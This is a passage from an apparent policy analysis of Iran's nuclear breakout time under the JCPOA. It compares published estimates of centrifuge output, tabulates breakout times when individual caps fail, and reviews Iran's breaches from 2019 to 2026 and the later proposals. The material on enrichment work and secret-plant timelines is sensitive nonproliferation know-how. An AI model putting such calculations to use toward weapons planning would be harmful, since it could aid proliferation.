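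The machine cap could fail quickly only if Iran could quickly reinstall its stored centrifuges. Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the following year, according to Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal*, whose author helped write the American fact sheet on the 2013 interim agreement. The paper also notes that machines tend to break when technicians rush the installation. Assuming Iran reinstalls IR-1s at 5,500 a year while enriching, the formula gives a breakout time of nearly eight months instead of three.

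Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, claimed in 2016 that Iran could restore its earlier enrichment capacity within 45 days, according to the Belfer Center's *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*. If that meant all 19,000 centrifuges, breakout would take a little over three months. Iran could also have started with its better machines. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) puts the breakout time at seven months if Iran redeployed its stored IR-2m centrifuges and twelve if it did not.

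Breaking only the cap on enrichment level gives the shortest breakout time of any single failure, but it does not reduce the total enrichment work. Iran would need about 200 kg of UF6 at 20 percent to make one bomb, and Natanz would take about ten months to produce it from the permitted stock. Iran would therefore do nearly all of the enrichment before the final dash, while it could still say that it was making reactor fuel. If inspectors were still at the plant, the other parties would have a clear violation to respond to during those months. If they let it continue, they would have less than four weeks of warning.

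### Hidden machines and buried ones

A secret plant of 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges could not make a bomb quickly from natural uranium. Its main effect would be to shorten a breakout at declared sites from 10.4 months to 8.7. Reconnecting the 1,044 machines left at Fordow would have had almost the same effect. The Washington Institute's *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* identified this possibility as a weakness of the Lausanne framework.

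A hidden plant is more dangerous if it can use declared material. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director-general for safeguards, explains in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that Iran could make low-enriched gas at a known plant and take it to a smaller secret one for the final enrichment. The 1,000 machines would need about 13 months with a large stockpile, but more than four years with only the permitted 300 kg. The stockpile cap therefore protects more against this kind of sneak-out than the cap on declared machines does, and inspectors might also notice the missing gas.

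Better machines would weaken that protection. A hidden plant with 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges, at 5 SWU each, could enrich enough natural uranium for a bomb in just over 11 months without touching the declared stock. Only the monitoring of centrifuge manufacture and uranium supply would guard against this kind of sneak-out. The formula gives the time a hidden plant would need, but the other parties would have that much warning only if they detected the plant on its first day.

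FPRI argues that Iran was unlikely to complete a breakout at Natanz, because air strikes could reach it, and would prefer Fordow, which lies deep underground. The site limit confined enrichment to Natanz, where inspectors were present daily and a military threat was more credible, though it did not reduce the enrichment work that Iran could do in a year. If Iran moved back to Fordow, a breakout might take longer than at Natanz and still be harder to stop.

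### The dispute over the IR-1

All these breakout times depend on the output of a single IR-1 centrifuge, which experts disagreed about for more than a decade. Arms Control Wonk's *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (2010) lists 33 published estimates. The earliest, from 2003, put the output as high as 15 SWU a year, and by the end of 2009 several were below 1. Joshua Pollack, who compiled the list, thought that the inspectors who first saw the machine had probably been comparing it with more modern centrifuges. The estimates fell after an Iranian official gave some figures in 2006, and again as the IAEA reported how much uranium the plant was producing.

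Some of the disagreement came from mixing up a centrifuge's nominal output, which is what it could do on paper, with its actual output, which is the average for machines in a working plant. Glaser calculates about 2.5 SWU a year for a machine like the P-1, the Pakistani centrifuge that Iran copied. Machines in Iran's plant averaged less than half of that.

The actual output of an IR-1 centrifuge was still in dispute in 2009. Ivan Oelrich and Ivanka Barzashka calculated 0.44 SWU from IAEA data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, while David Albright and Paul Brannan, of the Institute for Science and International Security, put it at 1.0 to 1.5. According to FPRI, Albright expected 3,000 IR-1s at Fordow to need about a year to make a bomb's worth of enriched uranium from natural uranium, whereas Oelrich and Barzashka expected four years. In Arms Control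 Wonk's *Estimating SWU with Expert Opinion* (2009), Pollack averaged six estimates of actual output and got 0.97, with one standard deviation spanning about 0.5 to 1.4. He concluded that public data could not give a single answer.

Later records narrowed the range. Glaser, Mian and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Limits for Iran's Centrifuge Program*, show how to calculate centrifuge performance from inspectors' measurements. Over 96 days, about 9,400 IR-1s took in 8,345 kg of natural UF6 and produced 754 kg of enriched UF6. That ratio is consistent with product enriched to 3.4 percent and tails of about 0.45 percent. The SWU formula then gives roughly 1,650 SWU, or about 0.7 SWU per machine per year. The machines Iran used to make 20 percent enriched uranium performed slightly better, at 0.8 to 1.0 SWU per year.

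A calculation like this measures the plant's actual output, which may have been less than the machines could produce. Heinonen and Simon Henderson argued in 2015 that broken machines and isolated sections of cascades could be lowering the average. They reported that Washington assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU when it calculated breakout time, while Tehran used 0.66. They also quoted Salehi as saying that IR-1s yielded "less than 2 SWUs" in practice. SWU can be expressed in kilograms of UF6 or of uranium, and they presumed that he meant UF6, which would make his figure about 1.3 SWU in uranium. On that basis, they put the breakout time under the Lausanne terms at seven or eight months.

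A reply defending the Brookings article argued that Iran had been trying to build up a large stock of enriched uranium and had little reason to hide what its machines could do. That is a reasonable argument for about 1 SWU, and the measurements support that figure better than 1.3, which depends on one remark and a guess about its units. The United States also had better evidence than outsiders did. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a New York Times report that the American government tested its assumptions on its own cascade of IR-1s.

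The next table shows how much the disagreement matters by changing only the output per machine in the same formula. Its figure of 0.79 SWU comes from the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, which calculated it from production at Natanz.

| SWU per IR-1 a year | Source of the figure | All limits hold | Only the stockpile cap fails | Only the machine cap fails |
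|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Federation of American Scientists | 21 months | 5.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 0.66 | Iran, 2015 | 14 months | 3.5 months | 3.8 months |
| 0.79 | Wisconsin Project | 12 months | 2.9 months | 3.2 months |
| 1.0 | Top of the American range, 2015 | 9.4 months | 2.3 months | 2.5 months |
| 1.3 | Washington Institute, from Salehi's remark | 7.2 months | 1.8 months | 1.9 months |

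An error in the estimate of the IR-1's output changes every column at once, a common-cause failure that can occur without any cap failing. If the machines enriched more than estimated, Iran could comply fully with the limit of 5,060 and the other parties would still have less warning than they believed. Heinonen and Henderson proposed limiting Iran's installed capacity to 5,000 SWU a year. This would prevent Iran from gaining capacity by running its machines better, but inspectors would have to measure the machines' performance as well as count them.

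### Why published estimates are longer

With all the limits in place, the formula's idealised 10 months is fairly close to the American government's estimate of one year. Without them, the two estimates are proportionally much further apart. The formula gives about three weeks for 19,000 IR-1s and a large stockpile, whereas the White House put Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months.

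Much of the difference is time when the plant is not doing useful work. Iran had arranged its cascades to make reactor-grade uranium. To reach 90 percent enrichment, it could reconnect them so that one group fed the next, or put the uranium back through the same cascades in batches. Glaser and colleagues allow two weeks for reconnecting. About half of the 19,000 machines were not running, and a cascade has to run for some time before operators can withdraw product, according to the Wisconsin Project. Centrifuges also break, and a plant loses some uranium when it turns the gas into metal.

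Such delays matter little in a ten-month breakout but a great deal in a three-week one. They also affect comparisons between stockpiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Fuel Negotiations* says a stock of 20 percent uranium would halve Iran's time to a bomb compared with low-enriched uranium. The formula gives a larger reduction for Natanz, from about 2.6 months to 0.9, but adding two weeks to both figures brings the reduction close to half.

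Analysts differ on how much to allow for these problems. In *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020), the Institute for Science and International Security says it starts with a modified version of the ideal calculation, then adjusts it with computer simulations and operating data. In *Greg Jones' Response to ISIS Critique of NPEC Calculations*, Jones objects to lengthening the estimates because of faults in the plant. He assumes only that the plant would keep producing as much separative work as before, so his figure already includes any inefficiency. Jones is right that subtracting for broken machines from an average that already includes them would count the losses twice. But his method does not show how well the plant would work after engineers rearranged it for a different job.

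As a result, estimates for nearly the same equipment can differ by months. FPRI cites a calculation by Albright's institute that breakout would take one year with 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium. Heinonen gets seven to eight months for 6,500 centrifuges and the same stock, and the formula gives between seven and eight months for 6,000.

Estimates can also agree because their different assumptions offset each other. The Wisconsin Project also gets one year for 5,060 machines, but it assumes no enriched uranium to start with, a lower output per machine and a bomb with only 16 kg of metal in its core. The smaller core shortens the estimate, and the other two assumptions lengthen it. With a core of that size and the project's estimate of processing losses, the table's assumptions would give about seven months. According to the Brookings article, a smaller core is unlikely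 because a state making its first bomb would want to be sure that it worked.

### How much warning is enough

If the parties require a year of warning, as the American negotiators did, Iran's limits are complementary. Losing either the stockpile cap or the machine cap cuts the idealised breakout time from about 10 months to less than three, and adding a few weeks for practical delays still leaves it far short of a year. The remaining limits would slow Iran down, but not enough to give the warning the negotiators wanted.

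If two months is enough, the stockpile and machine caps are redundant, because if either fails completely, the other still keeps Iran more than two months from a bomb's worth of uranium. If both fail, the time falls to three weeks. The margin is thin. If the IR-1 were 25 percent better than assumed, a single failure would leave just over two months, and at 1.3 SWU per machine it would leave slightly less. The other two caps don't back up the enrichment level cap in the same way, because they can't restore the lost time once Iran has a large enough stock at 20 percent.

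The two-month standard is even easier to meet on the government's own estimate, which put Iran two to three months from a bomb's worth of uranium before the deal, when neither cap was in force. A government content with two months of warning would have had little reason to bargain for either cap.

How much breakout time is enough depends on what the other parties would do with it. A Council on Foreign Relations working paper estimates that preparing a decisive American attack would take two weeks to several months, while organising economic pressure that could realistically change Iran's behaviour would take at least six months. A government that expects to bomb the plants could rely on one working cap, but one that expects to use sanctions needs every cap to hold. FPRI doubts that extra months would help, since Iran would be unlikely to change course mid-breakout, and argues that the prospect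 of a prompt attack might deter it better.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* puts the tipping point for breakout time at about one month, because the agreement's dispute process takes 30 days. Scaling up from official estimates, it calculates that Iran would need about 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges to break out in four weeks with the 300 kg cap on enriched uranium in force, and about 30,000 with a stockpile of about 1,800 kg. Iran had 19,000 before the deal, so by this standard, too, its breakout time would have stayed above the tipping point with neither cap in force.

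Any such threshold also has to include the time inspectors need to detect a violation. Heinonen divides breakout time into detection time and action time. If Iran did not hide its work, he expected the IAEA to notice within about two weeks and its board to act within another two, which would leave roughly a month and a half to respond after a single cap had failed. If Iran concealed the work, inspectors would depend on environmental samples. He allowed at least two months for the first results and at least one more for a second round and Iran's explanations. With either the stockpile cap or the machine cap gone, Iran could have finished enriching before the laboratory work was complete.

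## What happened when Iran crossed the limits one by one

Iran stopped observing the JCPOA's uranium limits in stages, starting in July 2019, so we can compare the calculated effect of losing each limit with what happened. This is an imperfect test of the calculations because Iran announced most of its breaches in advance and let inspectors watch. A government trying to build a bomb undetected might have broken different limits in a different order.

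### Heavy water in 2016

The first limit Iran exceeded was on heavy water, not enrichment. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen, and a reactor that uses it to slow neutrons can run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, the other material used in bombs. The JCPOA let Iran keep 130 tonnes of heavy water. On 17 February 2016, a month after Implementation Day, inspectors measured 130.9 tonnes, 0.7 percent over the cap, according to Newshub's *Iran 'briefly overstepped nuclear limit'* (2016). Iran then shipped 20 tonnes abroad, and Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, quoted an American official as saying that Iran had made no effort to hide anything.

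The second overshoot was smaller. Inspectors measured 130.0 tonnes of heavy water on 25 October 2016 and 130.1 tonnes on 8 November. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fourth Iran Deal Report* (2016) objected that Iran had kept producing heavy water for two weeks after the IAEA warned it that it had reached the cap. The paper argued that Iran had no excuse, since it could have poured the excess into a nearby river.

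Iran dealt with this excess by sending 11 tonnes abroad, which started an argument about what the cap covered. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Fifth Iran Nuclear Deal Report* put Iran's total heavy water stock at 135.2 tonnes, of which 124.2 were in Iran. Its analysts thought the cap should apply to the total. If it applied only to the stock inside the country, Iran could keep producing as long as someone abroad stored the surplus until it was sold, as Oman did.

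Neither overshoot affected uranium breakout, because heavy water is not used in uranium enrichment. A few extra tonnes also barely helped Iran towards a plutonium bomb. The Arms Control Association notes that Iran's heavy-water reactor at Arak was years from completion and that Iran had no plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. The agreement also required Iran to redesign the reactor and barred it from separating plutonium for 15 years. Because these other limits held, the heavy-water cap was redundant, and Iran could exceed it slightly without getting closer to a bomb.

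### The breaches of 2019

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and had reimposed American sanctions by that November, but Iran kept to the uranium limits for more than a year afterwards. On 3 May 2019, the United States threatened to sanction anyone who helped Iran sell or exchange surplus enriched uranium, according to The Iran Primer, a website of the United States Institute of Peace. Iran had relied on such exchanges to stay under the 300 kg cap. It could still have diluted the surplus or slowed its centrifuges, but it announced that it would stop observing the cap.

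On 1 July, the IAEA reported that Iran had a stock of 205.0 kg of enriched uranium, about two kilograms over the limit. A week later, Iran was enriching to 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 percent. In September, it began accumulating enriched uranium from advanced centrifuges at Natanz, including machines it had taken out of storage. In November, it resumed enrichment at Fordow, first in two cascades with about 340 IR-1 centrifuges and by late January in all six cascades.

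The table compares the Institute's estimates with those from the idealised formula. The formula column counts only the IR-1s at the main Natanz plant and Fordow, at 0.9 SWU each, and excludes uranium enriched to 2 percent or less.

| Date | Limits broken by then | Stock (kg of UF6) | Institute's estimate | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | None | 300 | 12.4 months, or 7 to 8 if Iran reinstalled its stored IR-2ms | 10.4 months |
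| August 2019 | Stockpile, enrichment level | 357 | Half a month less than before | 9.9 months |
| November 2019 | The same, plus advanced centrifuges and Fordow | 551 | 6 to 10 months | About 8 months |
| February 2020 | The same | 1,510 | 3.8 months (3.1 to 4.6) | 2.6 months |
| August 2020 | The same | 3,115 | 3.5 months (3.1 to 3.9) | About 2 months |

The August 2019 figure comes from *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report Analysis* (Albright and Stricker, 2019) and is easy to reproduce. Iran had about 39 kg more uranium than the cap allowed, and 25 kg of its stock was enriched to as much as 4.5 percent. Together, the extra uranium and the higher enrichment added about 185 separative work units (SWU) of completed enrichment work, which would have taken the permitted centrifuges two weeks. Albright and Stricker calculated that Natanz was producing only about 33 kg of UF6 a month when it could have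 produced 100.

By November, Iran had more uranium and more centrifuges enriching it. In that month's edition, Albright and Stricker (2019) estimated that enrichment capacity had risen by 36 percent, from 4,554 to 6,190 SWU a year. They multiplied the number of centrifuges of each type by that type's past output. For the IR-6, which had no record in a full cascade, they used 90 percent of the estimated output of a single machine. They lowered the breakout estimate from 8–12 months to 6–10, using new modelling by the Institute. The formula gives about eight months without the advanced machines and about six with them, both within their range.

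For February 2020, the Institute for Science and International Security used its adjusted version of the ideal formula. It assumed that Iran would reinstall two cascades of IR-1s a month during the breakout, and all 1,000 stored IR-2ms within three months. It left out the advanced machines already running at the Natanz pilot plant, which it thought would be complicated to use in a breakout. Its estimates ranged from 3.1 months, if the uranium was all at 4.5 percent and Iran needed no time to set up, to 4.6 months, if the uranium was at 3.5 percent and setting up took about three weeks. The 3.8-month figure is the middle of that range, which mostly reflects uncertainty about the uranium stock.

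Comparing that figure with the well-known twelve months exaggerates the fall in breakout time, because the US Department of Energy left the stored IR-2m centrifuges out of its twelve-month estimate, while the Institute included them in its 2020 estimate. With the stored IR-2ms counted, breakout time started at seven or eight months, and the breaches had roughly halved it.

Other analysts agreed that Iran's breakout time had shrunk but differed on how much. In mid-2020, the Arms Control Association reported estimates of three to six months and attributed the range to poor data about the advanced centrifuges and the mix of enrichment levels in the stock. It also cited a leaked Israeli assessment that Iran could make enough material for a bomb in six months but would need about two years to build the weapon. Nobody can check these figures against an actual breakout, because Iran never attempted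 one.

### What the remaining limits preserved

The formula can separate the effects of the breaches. On the February 2020 figures, restarting Fordow alone would have cut the idealised breakout time from 10.4 months to 8.6. The larger and slightly more enriched stock alone would have cut it to 3.1 months, and the two together cut it to 2.6. The stockpile breach therefore caused most of the drop. Breakout time fell by nearly eight months in less than eight months, about as fast as the formula predicted.

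The breaches also reinforced each other. Iran's output rose from about 33 kg of UF6 a month in the summer of 2019 to about 270 kg a month that winter, although more than a third of the winter's output was enriched to 2 percent or less. The 5,060 permitted centrifuges could have made about 100 kg a month, so the centrifuges at Fordow and the pilot plant helped the stock grow much faster than it could have if Iran had broken only the stockpile cap. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, quoted in the Iran Primer, judged that none of the breaches was a near-term threat but that together they were slowly shortening breakout time.

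A larger stock also made secret plants more dangerous. The Institute estimated that a hidden plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges, fed with low-enriched uranium from a declared site, could make enough material for a bomb in about 3.1 months. Before the deal, Iran had prepared space at Natanz for about 2,000 more IR-2ms than it installed, and the Institute says nobody outside Iran ever established how many IR-2ms it had built.

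Despite all this, Iran was still months from a bomb's worth of uranium, mostly because it kept to the limit on IR-1 centrifuges at its main plant at Natanz. On 5 January 2020, it said it would no longer observe any restriction on enrichment. Yet Masterson (2020), in *Iran Boosts Enriched Uranium Stockpile*, reports that in March the plant still had only 5,060 IR-1s. If Iran had reinstalled all its stored machines, the formula's breakout time would have been under four weeks. Iran also had not resumed building the Arak reactor to its original design, and it allowed inspections to continue.

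With enrichment capacity roughly fixed, adding low-enriched uranium eventually stopped shortening Iran's breakout time by much. The stock doubled between February and August 2020, but the Institute's estimate fell only from 3.8 months to 3.5. According to *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2020), Iran already had enough uranium to reach the shortest breakout time possible at that enrichment level with its existing plants. The extra uranium mattered for a second bomb, and the report suggested Iran might be able to produce enough material for one after 5.5 months in total.

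So the limit on machines and Iran's decision to stay below 5 percent preserved about three months of warning. As the calculation for a failed stockpile cap had suggested, this was more than the two-month standard but much less than the year American negotiators wanted. But by then Iran was keeping these limits by choice. In January 2021, it resumed enrichment to 20 percent at Fordow, and in April it began enriching to 60 percent.

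### One cause behind the breaches

Iran's breaches in 2019 had little to do with measurement mistakes, the problem that limits in different units protect against. Inspectors knew how much uranium Iran had to within a few kilograms. Iran had accepted every cap in exchange for sanctions relief, so the American withdrawal weakened its reason to keep any of them, which engineers would call a common-cause failure. Iranian officials linked the breaches to sanctions and offered to reverse them if the other parties delivered the economic benefits.

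American policy also directly made it harder for Iran to stay under two of the caps. In May 2019, Washington stopped permitting other countries to store Iran's surplus heavy water and threatened anyone who took its surplus uranium. Iran's heavy water stock reached 131.5 tonnes that November, then fell to 128.5 tonnes by August 2020 after Iran exported some to customers it would not name. Iran did not bring its uranium stock back down, and by then it was ten times the limit.

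The US withdrawal does not fully explain Iran's breaches. Iran stayed within the uranium limits for 14 months afterwards, so the other governments had time to offer it something that might have kept it in compliance. The Europeans set up a payment channel to get around the sanctions, but Iran said it did not work. Critics of the deal also point to problems that look independent of the sanctions. In early 2019, IAEA inspectors took samples at a Tehran warehouse that Iran had never declared, and the samples contained uranium particles. In November, Albright and Stricker reported that Iran was making centrifuge rotors from carbon fibre that was not under continuous IAEA surveillance. They suspected that Iran had a hidden stock or had bought the fibre abroad. That breach weakened the monitoring of centrifuge manufacture, one of the agreement's main protections against a secret plant.

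For the first year and a half, monitoring survived better than the deal's other protections. As Iran exceeded its limits, inspectors measured the excess every quarter. In February 2021, Iran ended short-notice inspections of undeclared sites, and inspectors later lost track of its centrifuges. Losing this oversight did more harm than another breach of a cap would have, because nobody could then judge how far Iran had exceeded the centrifuge limit or whether some of the centrifuges were in a secret plant.

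### Were the gradual steps a help?

Because the agreement had several limits, Iran had options between full compliance and leaving altogether. From July 2019 to January 2020, it took a step away from compliance roughly every two months. Its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, argued that the agreement's dispute provision, paragraph 36, allowed a party to stop performing some of its commitments. Iran could undo the stockpile breach within days or weeks by diluting the excess uranium.

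Supporters of the deal saw an advantage in Iran crossing the limits one by one. The Arms Control Association argued that advance notice, continued inspections and reversible steps supported Iran's claim that it wanted sanctions relief and was not racing for a bomb. The gradual breaches also left time to bargain, as 18 months passed between the first breach and the return to 20 percent enrichment. A state that can only obey an agreement or abandon it may abandon it sooner.

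Even a single cap can allow a long series of small steps, though. Iran exceeded the stockpile cap by two kilograms in July 2019 and by about 1,900 kg in August 2020. Several caps gave Iran more kinds of pressure to apply, including some that worried other governments out of proportion to their effect on breakout time. Restarting Fordow, for example, shortened breakout time by less than two months under the formula, but the plant's location inside a mountain made the step more worrying.

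The gradual approach also made it hard for the other parties to decide when to act. The European Union warned Iran in September 2019 that further breaches could force the European parties to begin withdrawing. When Fordow restarted in November, the European parties said they were "extremely concerned". In January 2020, France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the dispute process, whose first stage was supposed to last 15 days. Ten days later, the parties agreed to extend it, and they did not meet until 26 February. By then, Iran had more than a tonne of low-enriched uranium, and the breakout time meant to let governments respond had shrunk.

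Some of the steps were less reversible than Iran claimed. Albright and Stricker pointed out that Iran could give back enrichment capacity, but not its experience with advanced centrifuges. In November 2020, the European parties warned of "irreversible consequences" from research on these centrifuges. After that, Iran could still have returned to 300 kg of enriched uranium and 5,060 IR-1s within weeks, and its breakout time on paper would have recovered. But the research limits would not have regained their effect, because Iran would have been better prepared to install advanced centrifuges quickly.

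On balance, the gradual steps probably helped while inspectors had full access, because Iran remained months from a bomb's worth of uranium and kept offering to return to the limits. The harm came from having no agreed response to each step. By January 2021, Iran was enriching uranium to 20 percent under a law its parliament had passed, which made the policy harder for its negotiators to reverse.

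### The 60 percent stock and the wars

By June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to an IAEA estimate reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. At that level, nearly 99 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade uranium is complete. By the formula, one bomb would take about 49 kg of this stock and 62 SWU, so 440 kg could supply about nine bombs. A secret plant with 1,000 IR-1s would need less than a month per bomb if it had this material, compared with 13 months starting from a large low-enriched stock and about five years from natural uranium. These figures are idealised and assume that Iran can still reach the uranium and has working centrifuges.

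On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). This cut enrichment capacity, as a cap on centrifuges would, but the IAEA stopped its verification work when the bombing started and soon withdrew its inspectors. Since then, it has not been able to account for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

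Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran declared the agreement void in November. Another war began on 28 February 2026. By that November, the only site inspectors had visited since the 2025 strikes was the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November, which shows that the board had also asked for an account of Iran's centrifuges. The agency had received no information about declared facilities other than Bushehr. It could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use, but this is not evidence that Iran diverted any.

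The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters they believe it is in a tunnel network there. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that there was a "widespread impression" that the 60 percent stock was still near the plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. If both reports are right, the 60 percent stock, which would make a small plant dangerous, may be close to a plant that nobody has inspected.

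### What the 2026 proposals would limit

In June 2026, the United States and Iran reached a preliminary agreement to end the fighting. Ynet's *What's in the US-Iran deal* (2026) describes a framework of 14 articles in which Iran commits, at minimum, to diluting its enriched uranium on its own territory. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that the United States would in return waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides left how to deal with the uranium stock to later talks.

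The value of such a promise depends on how far Iran dilutes the uranium. Diluting 440 kg at 60 percent to 3.67 percent with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes of uranium, or about 13 tonnes of UF6. That is close to the 14 tonnes that the Institute says Iran had before the JCPOA took effect, and over 40 times what the agreement allowed. With that much, 5,060 IR-1s would need only about two and a half months to make enough for a bomb, as they would if the stockpile cap failed. To get more warning, the other parties would also need a cap on weight, unless Iran diluted the uranium to the natural level or sent it abroad.

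Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed 15 days after the June ceasefire agreement. In November, Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile* reported that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched stock and not resume enrichment. Those terms would reduce both the stock and enrichment capacity, which determine breakout time, to zero. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the 60 percent uranium but not to send it abroad, although Russia had offered to take it. Báo Mới's *Iran 'vạch lằn ranh đỏ', Mỹ cảnh báo về vũ khí* reported that he also said an earlier memorandum, from talks in Islamabad, was no longer on the table.

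By early December, Iran was offering to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours if the United States met seven conditions. Albeu's *Iran offers to reopen the Strait of Hormuz within 48 hours* lists the conditions, which include an end to the American naval blockade, the lifting of sanctions and the release of frozen Iranian assets. None of the seven would limit uranium, centrifuges or enrichment.

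## The case for fewer limits, and what single limits have missed

The JCPOA's caps gave less protection than one might expect from their number. If the aim was a year of warning, the deal needed all of them, and Iran abandoned them one after another once American sanctions returned. The other parties also had to give something up to obtain each cap and put effort into checking it. Some people who followed the negotiations thought those parties should have bargained for fewer limits, or for one simpler limit.

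### What an extra limit costs

Each extra limit needs a definition, a method of measurement and inspectors, and the other side will want something in return for it. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* (The National Interest, 2014), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued that the United States was bargaining for the wrong thing. The talks had stalled because Iran refused to dismantle any of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges and the Americans wanted it to run a few thousand at most. Acton found that all six countries the IAEA had found in violation of their commitments (Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria) had hidden nuclear work, and that none had diverted declared material while inspectors watched.

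He therefore proposed conceding on centrifuge numbers in exchange for better tools for finding secret plants. Inspectors could take environmental samples anywhere open to the public, monitor the non-nuclear materials used to make centrifuge feed, and interview scientists without minders.

Six cases are a small sample, and it would not include states that inspections and caps deterred from breaking out. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department official, also doubted that Iran would clearly prefer the secret route. In Brookings' *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran*, written in March 2014, he pointed out that a secret programme may need its own uranium, conversion plant, centrifuge workshop and enrichment plant. Iran would have to hide all of this during construction as well as operation. The number of declared centrifuges also affects the risk of secret plants, since a large declared programme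 makes it easier to hide purchases for a covert one, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015).

Extra limits also create more ways to break an agreement by accident. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2014), in *Five Compromises to Avoid in a Comprehensive Agreement with Iran*, considered a cap of about 100 kg on low-enriched uranium gas. They expected Iran to exceed it continually, "if only accidentally", because centrifuge and conversion plants do not run in a way that would keep the stock below it. They warned that repeated small violations would damage the credibility of the whole agreement and make serious ones harder to punish. Iran later stayed under a 300 kg cap for three and a half years, so a somewhat looser limit was workable. The heavy-water cap fits their warning better, since a harmless excess in late 2016 started an argument.

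### Trading machines against uranium

Separate caps also stop a state from accepting a lower limit on one item in exchange for a higher limit on another. According to Defense One, negotiators can hold breakout time steady by allowing more uranium and fewer centrifuges, or the reverse. Einhorn cites calculations by the Institute for Science and International Security that, for a breakout time of about six months, Iran could have either 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,500 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent, or 4,000 IR-1s, 1,000 kg of that gas and 100 kg enriched to nearly 20 percent. With 2,000 IR-1s and 1,500 kg of the 3.5 percent gas, breakout would take 12 to 14 months.

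If the other parties care only about breakout time, they should accept any combination of limits that gives the same one and let Iran choose the combination it minds least. According to the news agency IPS, Foreign Minister Zarif presented the basic idea of Iran's preferred option in Geneva in October 2013. Iran would convert its low-enriched gas to oxide powder until almost no gas remained, and it would not have to cut its centrifuges to a few thousand. John Kerry, the American secretary of state, wanted a breakout time of six to twelve months. By the idealised formula, 10,000 IR-1s with no enriched uranium would take 6.3 months, just inside his range.

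Albright and colleagues called this kind of trade unstable, because it would last only while Iran kept disposing of new uranium. With 10,000 centrifuges making almost 250 kg of gas a month, Iran could exceed its cap by 500 kg in two months. It could also turn the oxide back into gas within months.

The formula shows how the trade affects the protection left when a cap fails. Each row below gives the same 10.4-month breakout time as the JCPOA's caps, assuming an output of 0.9 SWU per machine. As before, a failed stockpile cap means 10,000 kg of low-enriched gas, and a failed machine cap means 19,000 IR-1s running at once.

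| IR-1s allowed | Stock allowed (kg of UF6) | Breakout if the stockpile cap fails | Breakout if the machine cap fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,070 | 0 | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |
| 5,060 (JCPOA) | 300 (JCPOA) | 2.6 months | 2.8 months |
| 4,050 | 600 | 3.2 months | 2.2 months |
| 2,700 | 1,000 | 4.8 months | 1.5 months |

Combinations of centrifuge and stockpile caps with equal breakout times do not carry equal risk. A government that distrusts the stockpile cap should want few machines, and one that fears Iran would quickly reinstall stored centrifuges should want little uranium. The JCPOA's limits are close to the combination that leaves the most breakout time after the more damaging of these two failures. The formula puts that combination at about 4,900 machines and 350 kg of uranium. The closeness may be a coincidence, because political bargaining helped set both numbers. Under the plan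 to keep 10,000 machines, a failure of the stockpile cap would have left a breakout time of only 1.3 months.

### Why not cap breakout time itself?

The agreement could in principle have let Iran own any mix of machines and uranium that kept its breakout time above twelve months. American officials already reasoned this way, saying in PBS's *Draft nuclear deal limits Iran's uranium centrifuges* that it was wrong to focus on centrifuge numbers alone because the one-year breakout time came from all the restrictions together. Albright (2014) likewise told the US Senate that the goal was a longer breakout time, to be achieved by cutting centrifuges and uranium stocks.

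Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium gas, but they cannot measure breakout time and have to calculate it from assumptions. Estimates of the IR-1's output differed enough to put the same plant on either side of a twelve-month limit, so Iran could have claimed to comply while Washington accused it of a violation.

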